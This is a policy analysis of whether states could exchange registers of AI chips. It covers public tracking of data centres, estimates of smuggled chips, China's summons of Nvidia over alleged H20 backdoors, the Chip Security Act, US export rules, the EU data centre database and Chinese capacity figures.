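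Governments tend to publish the figures that suit them. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a figure given at a 2025 computing conference, which put China's total AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops as of June (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second). That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the H100's 16-bit speed. A total like this can advertise progress without revealing where any chip is or who uses it. Coe and Vaynman assume that states volunteer whatever information helps them, so an agreement would mostly add information they would rather keep secret.

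Disclosure can also make a state safer. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they recognised that inspections would let Moscow see that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe think this worked because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces and economy, so inspectors learned little about anything else. AI chips are much less isolated. And a chip count could offer similar reassurance only if it was lower than the rival feared.

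### What outsiders can already see

These risks shrink if the rival has the information anyway. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 this way. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Large data centres are also easy to spot, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that companies finish some in under two years. A limit on only the largest sites might not need a declaration.

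Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centres without classified information. They look for cooling units outside or on top of the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and found buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits filed with American local governments often give the number and size of the generators, and sometimes include blueprints.

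Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the hub initially tracked 13 large American data centres, with about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A small research group can thus locate roughly half of the world's AI compute from public and commercial sources.

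Most of the other half is probably in places that are harder to find. Epoch AI says its searches miss many sites under 100 megawatts, though one such site can still run tens of thousands of H100s. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. The database is also weighted towards the United States. Permits are less helpful in China, though other written sources partly make up for this. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider, identifies 856 organisations involved in China's building programme and cites a count of more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, though an announced data centre may still be empty.

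Even after finding a building, an observer can't be sure what it contains. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the power available to a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It usually has to infer the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, as it did at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists the chips there as Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, but only as an estimate.

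Intelligence agencies can certainly see more than this, with better satellites and spies. Companies can already buy a private model of the same kind from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But nobody outside government knows how complete the agencies' classified information is. ChinaTalk could only express hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate of China's compute.

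Judged against public sources alone, a register like MIRI's would add the following:

| Entry in the register | What outsiders can find now | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Rough estimates, and some published totals | A total it could check site by site |
| Addresses of large sites | Many, especially in the United States | The remainder, including more of China's |
| Addresses of small or classified sites | Few | Nearly all of them |
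| Chip types and quantities at each site | Estimates based on power and purchases | Exact figures |
| Interconnects | Very little | Which chips can work together on one job |
| Serial numbers | Almost none | The identity of each chip |

Declaring the addresses of the largest sites would therefore carry the least risk for a state, especially the United States. Declaring small and classified sites, and the exact number of chips at each location, would carry the most. Verifiers also need those entries most, since small sites are the most likely places to hide chips. Serial numbers would be new information too, but they are of little use for planning an air strike. Checking them against a manufacturer's sales records could show who first bought each chip and whether it entered the country legally, which is more of a commercial and diplomatic problem than a military one.

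## Why a chip count is an economic and diplomatic liability

An honest chip register is a problem for China partly because many of its chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the country's compute at the end of 2025. Listing them in MIRI's register would help American investigators find the suppliers, while omitting them would make China's first declaration false.

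### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates to reach a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists have alleged were diverted from legitimate supply chains. About half of these come from a single American case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Much of the rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, although Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not ruled on many of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI discounted the total to account for this, then scaled it up on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of diversion becomes public. The resulting estimate has a median of 530,000.

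The other estimate multiplies the number of chip sellers inside China by the volume each one handles, and gives a median of 700,000. The two medians are fairly close, but the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom. The evidence on sellers is thin. For a study of smuggling in 2024, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

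Even a declaration that gave only a national total would narrow that range a great deal. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If Beijing had declared 1.9 million, American officials could have subtracted the 1.2 million and concluded that about 700,000 were smuggled. The result would still have been rough, because the figure for China's own production is also an estimate.

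Declaring serial numbers would be worse for smugglers than declaring a chip count. If Nvidia's records showed that 2,000 chips in one Chinese data centre had first gone to the same distributor in Malaysia, investigators could start with that distributor. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese owners would mainly fear losing their supply, but their suppliers abroad could face prosecution.

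Investigators currently work from much less information. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

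Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China, and American rules have generally allowed this. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers there, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Fortune (2025) summarised. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. Malaysia would not have to name the tenant in its register, but if it declared far more compute than its own companies could plausibly use, American officials would want to know who was renting the rest.

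China has good reason to expect other states to act on a declared chip count. The export rule of November 2026 already covers foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. ChinaTalk says the United States needs customer checks "to enforce the policies we have already implemented", and offers its own count of China's compute as a tool for policymakers.

### What a count would reveal about Chinese factories

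Chinese chip production is also hard to see from outside. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to ship. TrendForce, a market research firm, summarised a report whose "highly optimistic" case has Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

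A register lists chips by type, and for Huawei's chips the type gives a strong hint about where the memory came from. Fast chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese companies make little of it so far. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 breaks down like this:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese-made memory |
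| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the year's chips therefore depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of this memory in 2026. If China's registers for 2027 showed large numbers of new 910Cs, American officials would suspect that foreign HBM was still getting in. They would also know how much that supply mattered, since Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Analysts have already worked out much of this by other means, including a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies made by TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. But regular declarations would let them follow the shortage quarter by quarter.

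A low figure for Chinese production also gives American hawks an argument. When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. A high figure might help China more. One argument for selling it chips is that a complete ban speeds up the development of Chinese replacements, and a declaration showing Huawei's output doubling every year would support that view. But hawks could cite the same number as proof that the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment were too loose. Beijing can't know in advance which interpretation would prevail, and as long as it publishes nothing, it can decide case by case what to reveal.

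### Location tracking and the H20 summons

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors, meaning hidden ways to reach or control a chip remotely, and to submit proof. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location trackers, an apparent reference to the proposed Chip Security Act, and that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) quotes the regulator as acting under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security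 and personal information. The story soon spread widely on Chinese social media, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

Nvidia denied the charge the same week. A spokesperson told AP, "NVIDIA does not have 'backdoors' in our chips" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

The regulator publicly based its case on statements by American politicians and experts, but it may have had other motives. Washington had lifted its ban on H20 sales about two weeks earlier, and Epoch AI notes that China afterwards restricted imports of the chip, which helped Huawei.

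Later that year Nvidia did build a way to locate its chips, as Reuters reported in December 2025 in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. According to TechInformed, the customer installs a program that collects data from the chips and estimates which country they are in by timing their messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, presents the program as an optional service that helps operators monitor temperature, power use and performance.

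Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify its chips' locations without weakening their security. That addresses the fear of a backdoor but not the complaint about surveillance, because an American company would still receive data on where Chinese customers keep their chips. Smugglers can also avoid the check by not installing the program, as long as it is optional. Catching them would require a compulsory check, which is what the Chinese regulator objected to.

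The H200 sales met the same suspicion. The American terms required the chips to pass through the United States for testing before going to China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says this heightened Chinese fears of tampering. Washington had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to 750,000 in total, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May 2026. Trump said China preferred to develop its own chips. The Fudan paper attributes the lack of deliveries to the American conditions, which also included giving the US government a share of the sales revenue. Both explanations could be true, and the episode at least suggests that Beijing will delay large purchases over conditions it dislikes.

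China could declare its chips without any of this technology, by compiling a register from its own companies' records. The difficulty comes when other states want to check the register. Remote location checks could spare China visits from foreign inspectors, but with Nvidia's version, an American company would do the checking. Huawei could run a similar service for its own chips, but American officials would presumably distrust its results, just as Beijing distrusts Nvidia's.

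### "One-way transparency"

Chinese analysts also object that the United States demands information without offering any. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*, a Fudan University paper by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao (March 2026), makes this objection most fully. It discusses a draft American rule that would have sorted chip exports worldwide by size. Buyers of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have needed advance approval, and to get it they would have had to disclose the data centre's purpose, who was renting its compute, and even the architecture of the AI models. Yao and Li call this "a largely one-way transparency requirement". Above 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in the American AI sector.

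American officials might also have claimed the right to enter foreign data centres and read their operating logs. Yao and Li argue that Washington would then have treated data centres on another country's soil as an American "enclave". Their example is Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with compute from 200,000 GB300s. By their reading, every site Nscale runs in Europe would have come under American scrutiny.

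The administration withdrew the rule on 13 March, before it took effect and eleven days before the analysis appeared. Yao and Li were working from press accounts of a leaked draft and partly guessing how officials would have applied it. They also write from a Chinese university about a policy aimed partly at China. They describe European and South-East Asian worries, but their references include no statement by a European government. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, raised a similar objection. He thought the draft could help stop chips from spreading, but called its licence requirements "overly broad" and said they raised concerns that Washington wanted leverage over its allies.

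Governments that want American chips have mostly accepted American conditions. Yao and Li cite the US decision in November 2025 to allow the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a Saudi and an Emirati company. They report that the United Arab Emirates had accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years.

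Malaysia has also cooperated. In March 2025 its then trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had set up a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune. Yet in December 2026 his successor was still asking Washington for the importers' names. One-way transparency has thus left Malaysia's ministers knowing less than a foreign government about the chips arriving in their own country.

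If states exchanged registers, the United States would have to declare its chips too, which would remove part of this grievance. The exchange would do less for smaller states. Under the MIRI draft, a training run above 10²² FLOP in any country needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A French or Malaysian laboratory would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, and neither France nor Malaysia would start with a seat on the council that runs the agreement.

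### Customer lists and building plans

Companies have their own reasons to keep chip counts secret. A competitor who knows the number and type of a company's chips can estimate how large a model the company could train and how much capacity it has left to rent out. A supplier with the same information can judge how badly the company needs the next delivery.

Even the largest chip sellers publish little detail about their sales. Nvidia reported $102 billion of revenue from computing products in its 2025 financial year, but according to Epoch AI, the company doesn't consistently break sales down by chip, so outsiders have to infer the mix from remarks on earnings calls. Information about data centre plans is equally hard to get. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly one gigawatt that might partly open in late 2027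 or early 2028, but the information comes from unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has confirmed none of it. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because they had too little information.

Aggregating the figures protects companies less than it would in most industries, because few companies own large numbers of chips. If Arvenia, the invented country with two big operators and a university, published only national totals by chip type, it would report 40,016 H100s. Anyone who knew that one cloud company owned nearly all of them could work out that company's inventory to within 16 chips. American totals would have the same weakness. Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centres, so a national count of Trainiums is very nearly a count of Amazon's.

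Cloud companies are most protective of their customers' names. Yao and Li write that under the draft American rule, a company that refused to name its customers would probably get no chips, while one that named them might lose their trust. An inventory wouldn't normally include customers, and because it covers chips already installed, it would reveal building plans only as the chips arrived. But declaring where chips are tends to lead to questions about who uses them, and in 2021 chip companies resisted giving customer data even to the US Commerce Department.

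Restricting the register to officials would limit the commercial damage only if they kept it from their own countries' companies. American cloud providers would doubt that Beijing would keep their inventories from Huawei or Alibaba. Chinese companies could have the same doubt about Washington, whose officials work closely with American chip and cloud firms on export policy.

### Who declares for Taiwan

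TSMC's production records would help to check what other countries declare, but Taiwan could hardly sign the treaty. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, and China claims it as its territory. If Beijing included Taiwan's chips in its declaration, Taipei and Washington would object. If nobody declared them, the register would omit the chips on the island where most advanced chips are made.

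Scher and colleagues propose to copy the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants. The United States and Taiwan signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1955. A later agreement between the two governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) transferred responsibility for checking Taiwan's nuclear material from the United States to the agency. The IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) sets out the terms. (Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission dates the signing to 1964, but the IAEA issued the document the commission refers to in March 1972.) In 1998, earlier than most IAEA members, Taiwan accepted the stricter checks of the agency's Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters.

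Taiwan can thus submit to inspections even though most governments don't treat it as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and it isn't a member of the agency. It has also said several times that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. But it has no say in how the agency works. A commentary in Defense One (2020) argued that Taiwan deserves a role there, but acknowledged that the UN's 1971 decision to withdraw recognition creates serious legal obstacles.

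This model would be harder to apply to chips than to reactors. The nuclear arrangement grew out of an American cooperation agreement, which gave Washington a natural role. In chips, the United States is the customer, and TSMC's records would show what each client had ordered. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would pass whatever it received to China as well, so Taiwan would be giving its most important company's order book to the government that claims the island. Taiwan might agree under American pressure or in return for a security guarantee, but the nuclear precedent contains no example of Taiwan accepting anything like that.

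### What a state could gain by declaring

The most tangible benefit to weigh against these liabilities is access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to states without proper safeguards. Members would track their own advanced chips and would not export large quantities to any state that failed an international agency's checks. Scher and colleagues would likewise offer members of their treaty security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions in reserve.

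Such an offer could change Arvenia's decision. In the earlier example, Arvenia refused because the full register reduced its security by 13 and the deal was worth only 10. If membership also secured its supply of H100s, and that was worth 5, the deal would be worth 15 and Arvenia would sign. But if listing its chips also exposed smuggled ones or drove away cloud customers, and that harm came to 3, the total harm would be 16 and Arvenia would refuse again.

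The Gulf deals suggest that access to American chips is a strong incentive for states that need them and have no industry of their own. Malaysia might also be able to answer the suspicion that chips disappear there, since a verified count could show that the servers it imported were still in place. If they were not, the government would at least know where to look.

The incentive is weaker for China, which can buy chips from Huawei and has already let approved purchases of H200s sit undelivered. China might instead value the chance to reassure Americans who fear it has a secret lead, since a truthful declaration would probably confirm that it has far less compute than the United States. But the same number would also support McGuire's argument for keeping the controls, which China wants lifted.

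The United States doesn't need anyone's permission to buy chips, so its gain from exchanging chip counts would be information, above all about China. It can already learn much of what it wants to know about most other countries by making disclosure a condition of chip exports, so it has little reason to give them its own count in return.

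## How governments count chips at home

Governments have tried several times to build something like a chip register for their own use, though they would never give it to a rival. The most ambitious American attempt began in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

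### The American cluster reports

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the armed forces. Under the act, officials can demand reports, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The department justified applying it to AI in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and satellites were adopting AI models, so the government needed to know how many American companies had the hardware to develop such models.

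On 26 January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing powerful models with possible military uses, or planning to. On 11 September it published a draft rule that would have made such reports quarterly. A company would have had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. It would also have had to report any cluster whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Converted into chips at the H100's 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold is

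10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

That is more than 6,000 times the 16 H100s that trigger the duty to declare in the MIRI draft. The rule did not specify a numerical precision, so at the H100's faster 8-bit speed, about 51,000 chips would have been enough. The two thresholds are consistent, since a cluster exactly at the computing-speed threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

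The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. The rule would have required little work because it covered so little. A company with ten unconnected clusters of 50,000 H100s each could have owned half a million chips without having to report any of the clusters. This narrow coverage was reasonable for officials who wanted to know who could build the next frontier model, but nobody could have used the results as a national inventory.

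Under the draft, a company would have emailed the department by the 15th of January, April, July and October with notice of any qualifying training run or cluster that it planned for the next six months. A company that had reported once would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to add. The department would have replied to a notice with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover training, the security of the finished model and the results of safety tests. The department could also have asked about chip types and serial numbers, but the draft did not require it to.

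The duty applied to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. An American company's cluster in Malaysia could therefore have counted.

The Defense Production Act also forbids officials from publishing what companies tell them, unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The department called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it.

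President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, so quarterly reporting never began. The January 2024 survey did give officials one set of answers.

### Counting through export licences

Export rules let the US government count chips in other countries. In January 2025, a few days before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen close partners could buy as many advanced AI chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Each remaining country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, although companies there could apply for permission to exceed that limit.

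To enforce the cap, the Commerce Department would have had to keep a running total of American AI chips for each country in the middle group. A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap, so 30 small buyers could have brought in more chips than the cap allowed for the whole country. But buyers still had to notify the department of these small orders, which would have given it a fuller record than the cap required.

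Cloud companies from the United States and its closest partners could get a single authorisation to build in the middle group. They had to meet 19 requirements, including reporting the chips they installed. An American company also had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia. To prove it had stayed within the limit, it would have had to count its chips country by country.

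CSIS thought the rule would hit Malaysia hardest, because data centres there were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027. It also expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there to break the 7% limit. Some foreign governments and American companies therefore opposed the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department objected that the rule burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

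The tiered export draft of 2026, which would have required larger buyers to disclose more, lasted even less time. Bloomberg reported on it on 5 March, and shares in Nvidia and AMD fell. According to Fudan University, a White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls". The administration withdrew it on 13 March. Three days later the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and security software for sale abroad, which it would help promote.

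Under an older programme that is still in place, a foreign company can apply to become a "validated end-user" (VEU) and receive certain American goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the company must let American officials inspect the sites where it will use the goods, and it often has to send regular reports on that use. These conditions are set out in *What are the compliance requirements of the VEU program?*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. American officials can therefore already inspect some foreign sites without a treaty on AI chips, though companies that don't want the privilege don't have to agree to these terms.

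### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would extend this kind of checking to all exports of advanced AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in May 2025. The Senate version would have required a company to report credible information that someone had moved a chip from its licensed location, diverted it to another user or tampered with it.

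The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Committee chairman Brian Mast justified the bill entirely by rivalry with China. "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

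The revised bill would require a "chip security mechanism" for each exported chip. The Commerce Department could choose among several kinds, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site, signed statements that all the chips are accounted for, and location checks using timed signals. The first two are ordinary stocktaking and need no new technology. In a July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website, only companies with American headquarters, or their subsidiaries, could sign the statements, and only if they kept secure control of the chips.

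Lawmakers also gave the department more time, as Rehman (2026) pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman is a blogger who says she has no legal training, but she quotes the bill at length.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Require reports of diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
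| Assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, up to 2 years after the assessment |

Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out before they arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this in its own rules, since nothing she quotes forbids surprise visits.

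Under the most important provision for an inventory, the department could keep a record of the location and end user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. Rehman would make the record compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

The work of counting would fall mainly on companies. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projects that the department would need only ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not visit every foreign data centre with American chips, so they would mostly check what exporters and buyers sent them. The bill would also require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence to answer the department's requests for information. The office expects them to have that information readily available, which suggests that much of the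 inventory already exists in company files.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they would undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked the committee to let technical experts evaluate the methods before making any compulsory. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argued that companies have good commercial reasons to check where chips are, but a government mandate would make American technology look government-controlled.

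Location signals can also be faked. *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, notes that this is easy when a chip reports its own location or when the location is inferred from the layout of a network. The centre compares the Chip Security Act with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, which only one commercial telephone used. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Cotton, who sponsored the Senate bill, conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that investigators needed something better than they had.

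These objections are strongest against compulsory hardware and much weaker against audits and signed statements, which the committee's text also permits. The industry was divided over the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of it, expecting better checks to bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

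Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association but may never have shared the association's doubts that chip tracking is feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered "yeah, of course we can do this". This is Foster's recollection of a conversation, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment.

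Nvidia's next steps support Foster's account. In November 2026 it began requiring South-East Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to provide chip locations for American government audits, as The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

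The announcement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions from House committees about export controls, so political pressure probably prompted it more than any advance in technology did. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if all are recent models, they make up only around 1% of the world's AI compute.

### The defence bill of December 2026

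Supporters of the Chip Security Act attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that authorises American military spending. By mid-November the Senate's version included it and two other bills on chip exports to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, promised to work to keep the provisions. The Trump administration had commented on parts of the package but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

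On 4 December, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, had agreed to include all three bills in the final package. The negotiators had made only small changes. By her account, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

At that point the Chip Security Act was likely to pass but was not yet law. Congress had not voted on the final package, and the White House could still ask for changes. Late in 2025, Nvidia and the White House had got a different chip export bill removed from that year's defence package. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, published the day before Scott's approval became public, quoted an advocate of the bills who gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance.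 It also quoted Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

### What Washington would know

If the act passes in December 2026, the department will have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms. If the department also keeps the optional record, the United States will start building a list of advanced American chips in other countries, with their locations and users. No foreign government would have to sign or ratify anything. A buyer who refused to cooperate could lose access to the chips.

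The list would omit the 72% of AI compute that Epoch AI places in the United States, as well as the Huawei and smuggled chips that make up much of China's 10%. It would mainly cover the 18% in the rest of the world, most of which uses American-designed chips.

The record would also start with a gap. The duty begins when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so chips that stay in the same racks with the same owner would not trigger it. But if quarterly sales of compute keep doubling every nine months, chips sold before the rule would make up about half of total compute nine months later and a quarter after 18 months. The record could therefore become fairly complete for friendly countries within a few years, even if nobody counted the older chips.

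### Europe's data centre database

The European Union already collects information on data centres from all its member states, but it does so to reduce energy use. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires operators to report on any data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the next in May 2025, with annual reports after that.

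Operators report the site's location, owner, floor area, equipment power demand, and yearly energy and water use. They also give a general measure of server capacity, but they do not have to count AI chips or name their types. About 700 H100s, at 700 watts each, would reach the reporting threshold, and fewer would be enough once the servers' other components are included. Email servers drawing the same amount of power would also reach it.

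These figures can still put an upper limit on the number of AI chips at a site. If a data centre's equipment can draw 10 megawatts, it cannot run more than about 14,000 H100s at full power. A site that later declared 30,000 would have to explain the difference. The figures cannot set a lower limit, because the site may have no H100s at all.

Of the rules described here, the European one comes closest to a declaration between states, because site-level data from each country goes into a database run by an institution above the national governments. Several features make this tolerable. The regulation exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. Data on individual sites is confidential, and the European Commission publishes only totals for each country and for the EU. EU law also already binds the members, and they are not preparing to fight one another. A similar database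 shared by the United States and China would have neither of these last two advantages.

### China's national totals

Chinese ministries count computing capacity partly because they set targets for it. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and five other departments called for more than 300 exaflops of total capacity by 2025. The ministry has since been building a national platform that collects data on computing centres through provincial branches. The public can see national totals and some regional ones, but not which chips are at which site.

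Even the totals are hard to interpret. The National Data Administration put China's AI computing capacity at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, but the figure announced for June 2025 was 788, almost nine times as high. China can't have installed that much in six months. The newer figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers, and the older one is probably for slower operations on 32-bit numbers.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to get official permission before giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A Chinese data centre operator could therefore break the law by giving American investigators a list of its Nvidia chips without permission.

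### How close these rules come to a declaration

These rules would describe Arvenia's chips very differently. Suppose that its companies were subject to the American draft rule of 2024 and to the European regulation, and that all its H100s arrived after the Chip Security Act took effect:

| Rule | Port city: 40,000 H100s | Inland valley: 25,000 Ascend 910Cs | University: 16 H100s and 8 Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
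| American draft rule of 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chip Security Act, with the optional record | 40,000 chips, with location and user | Nothing | 16 chips, with location and user |
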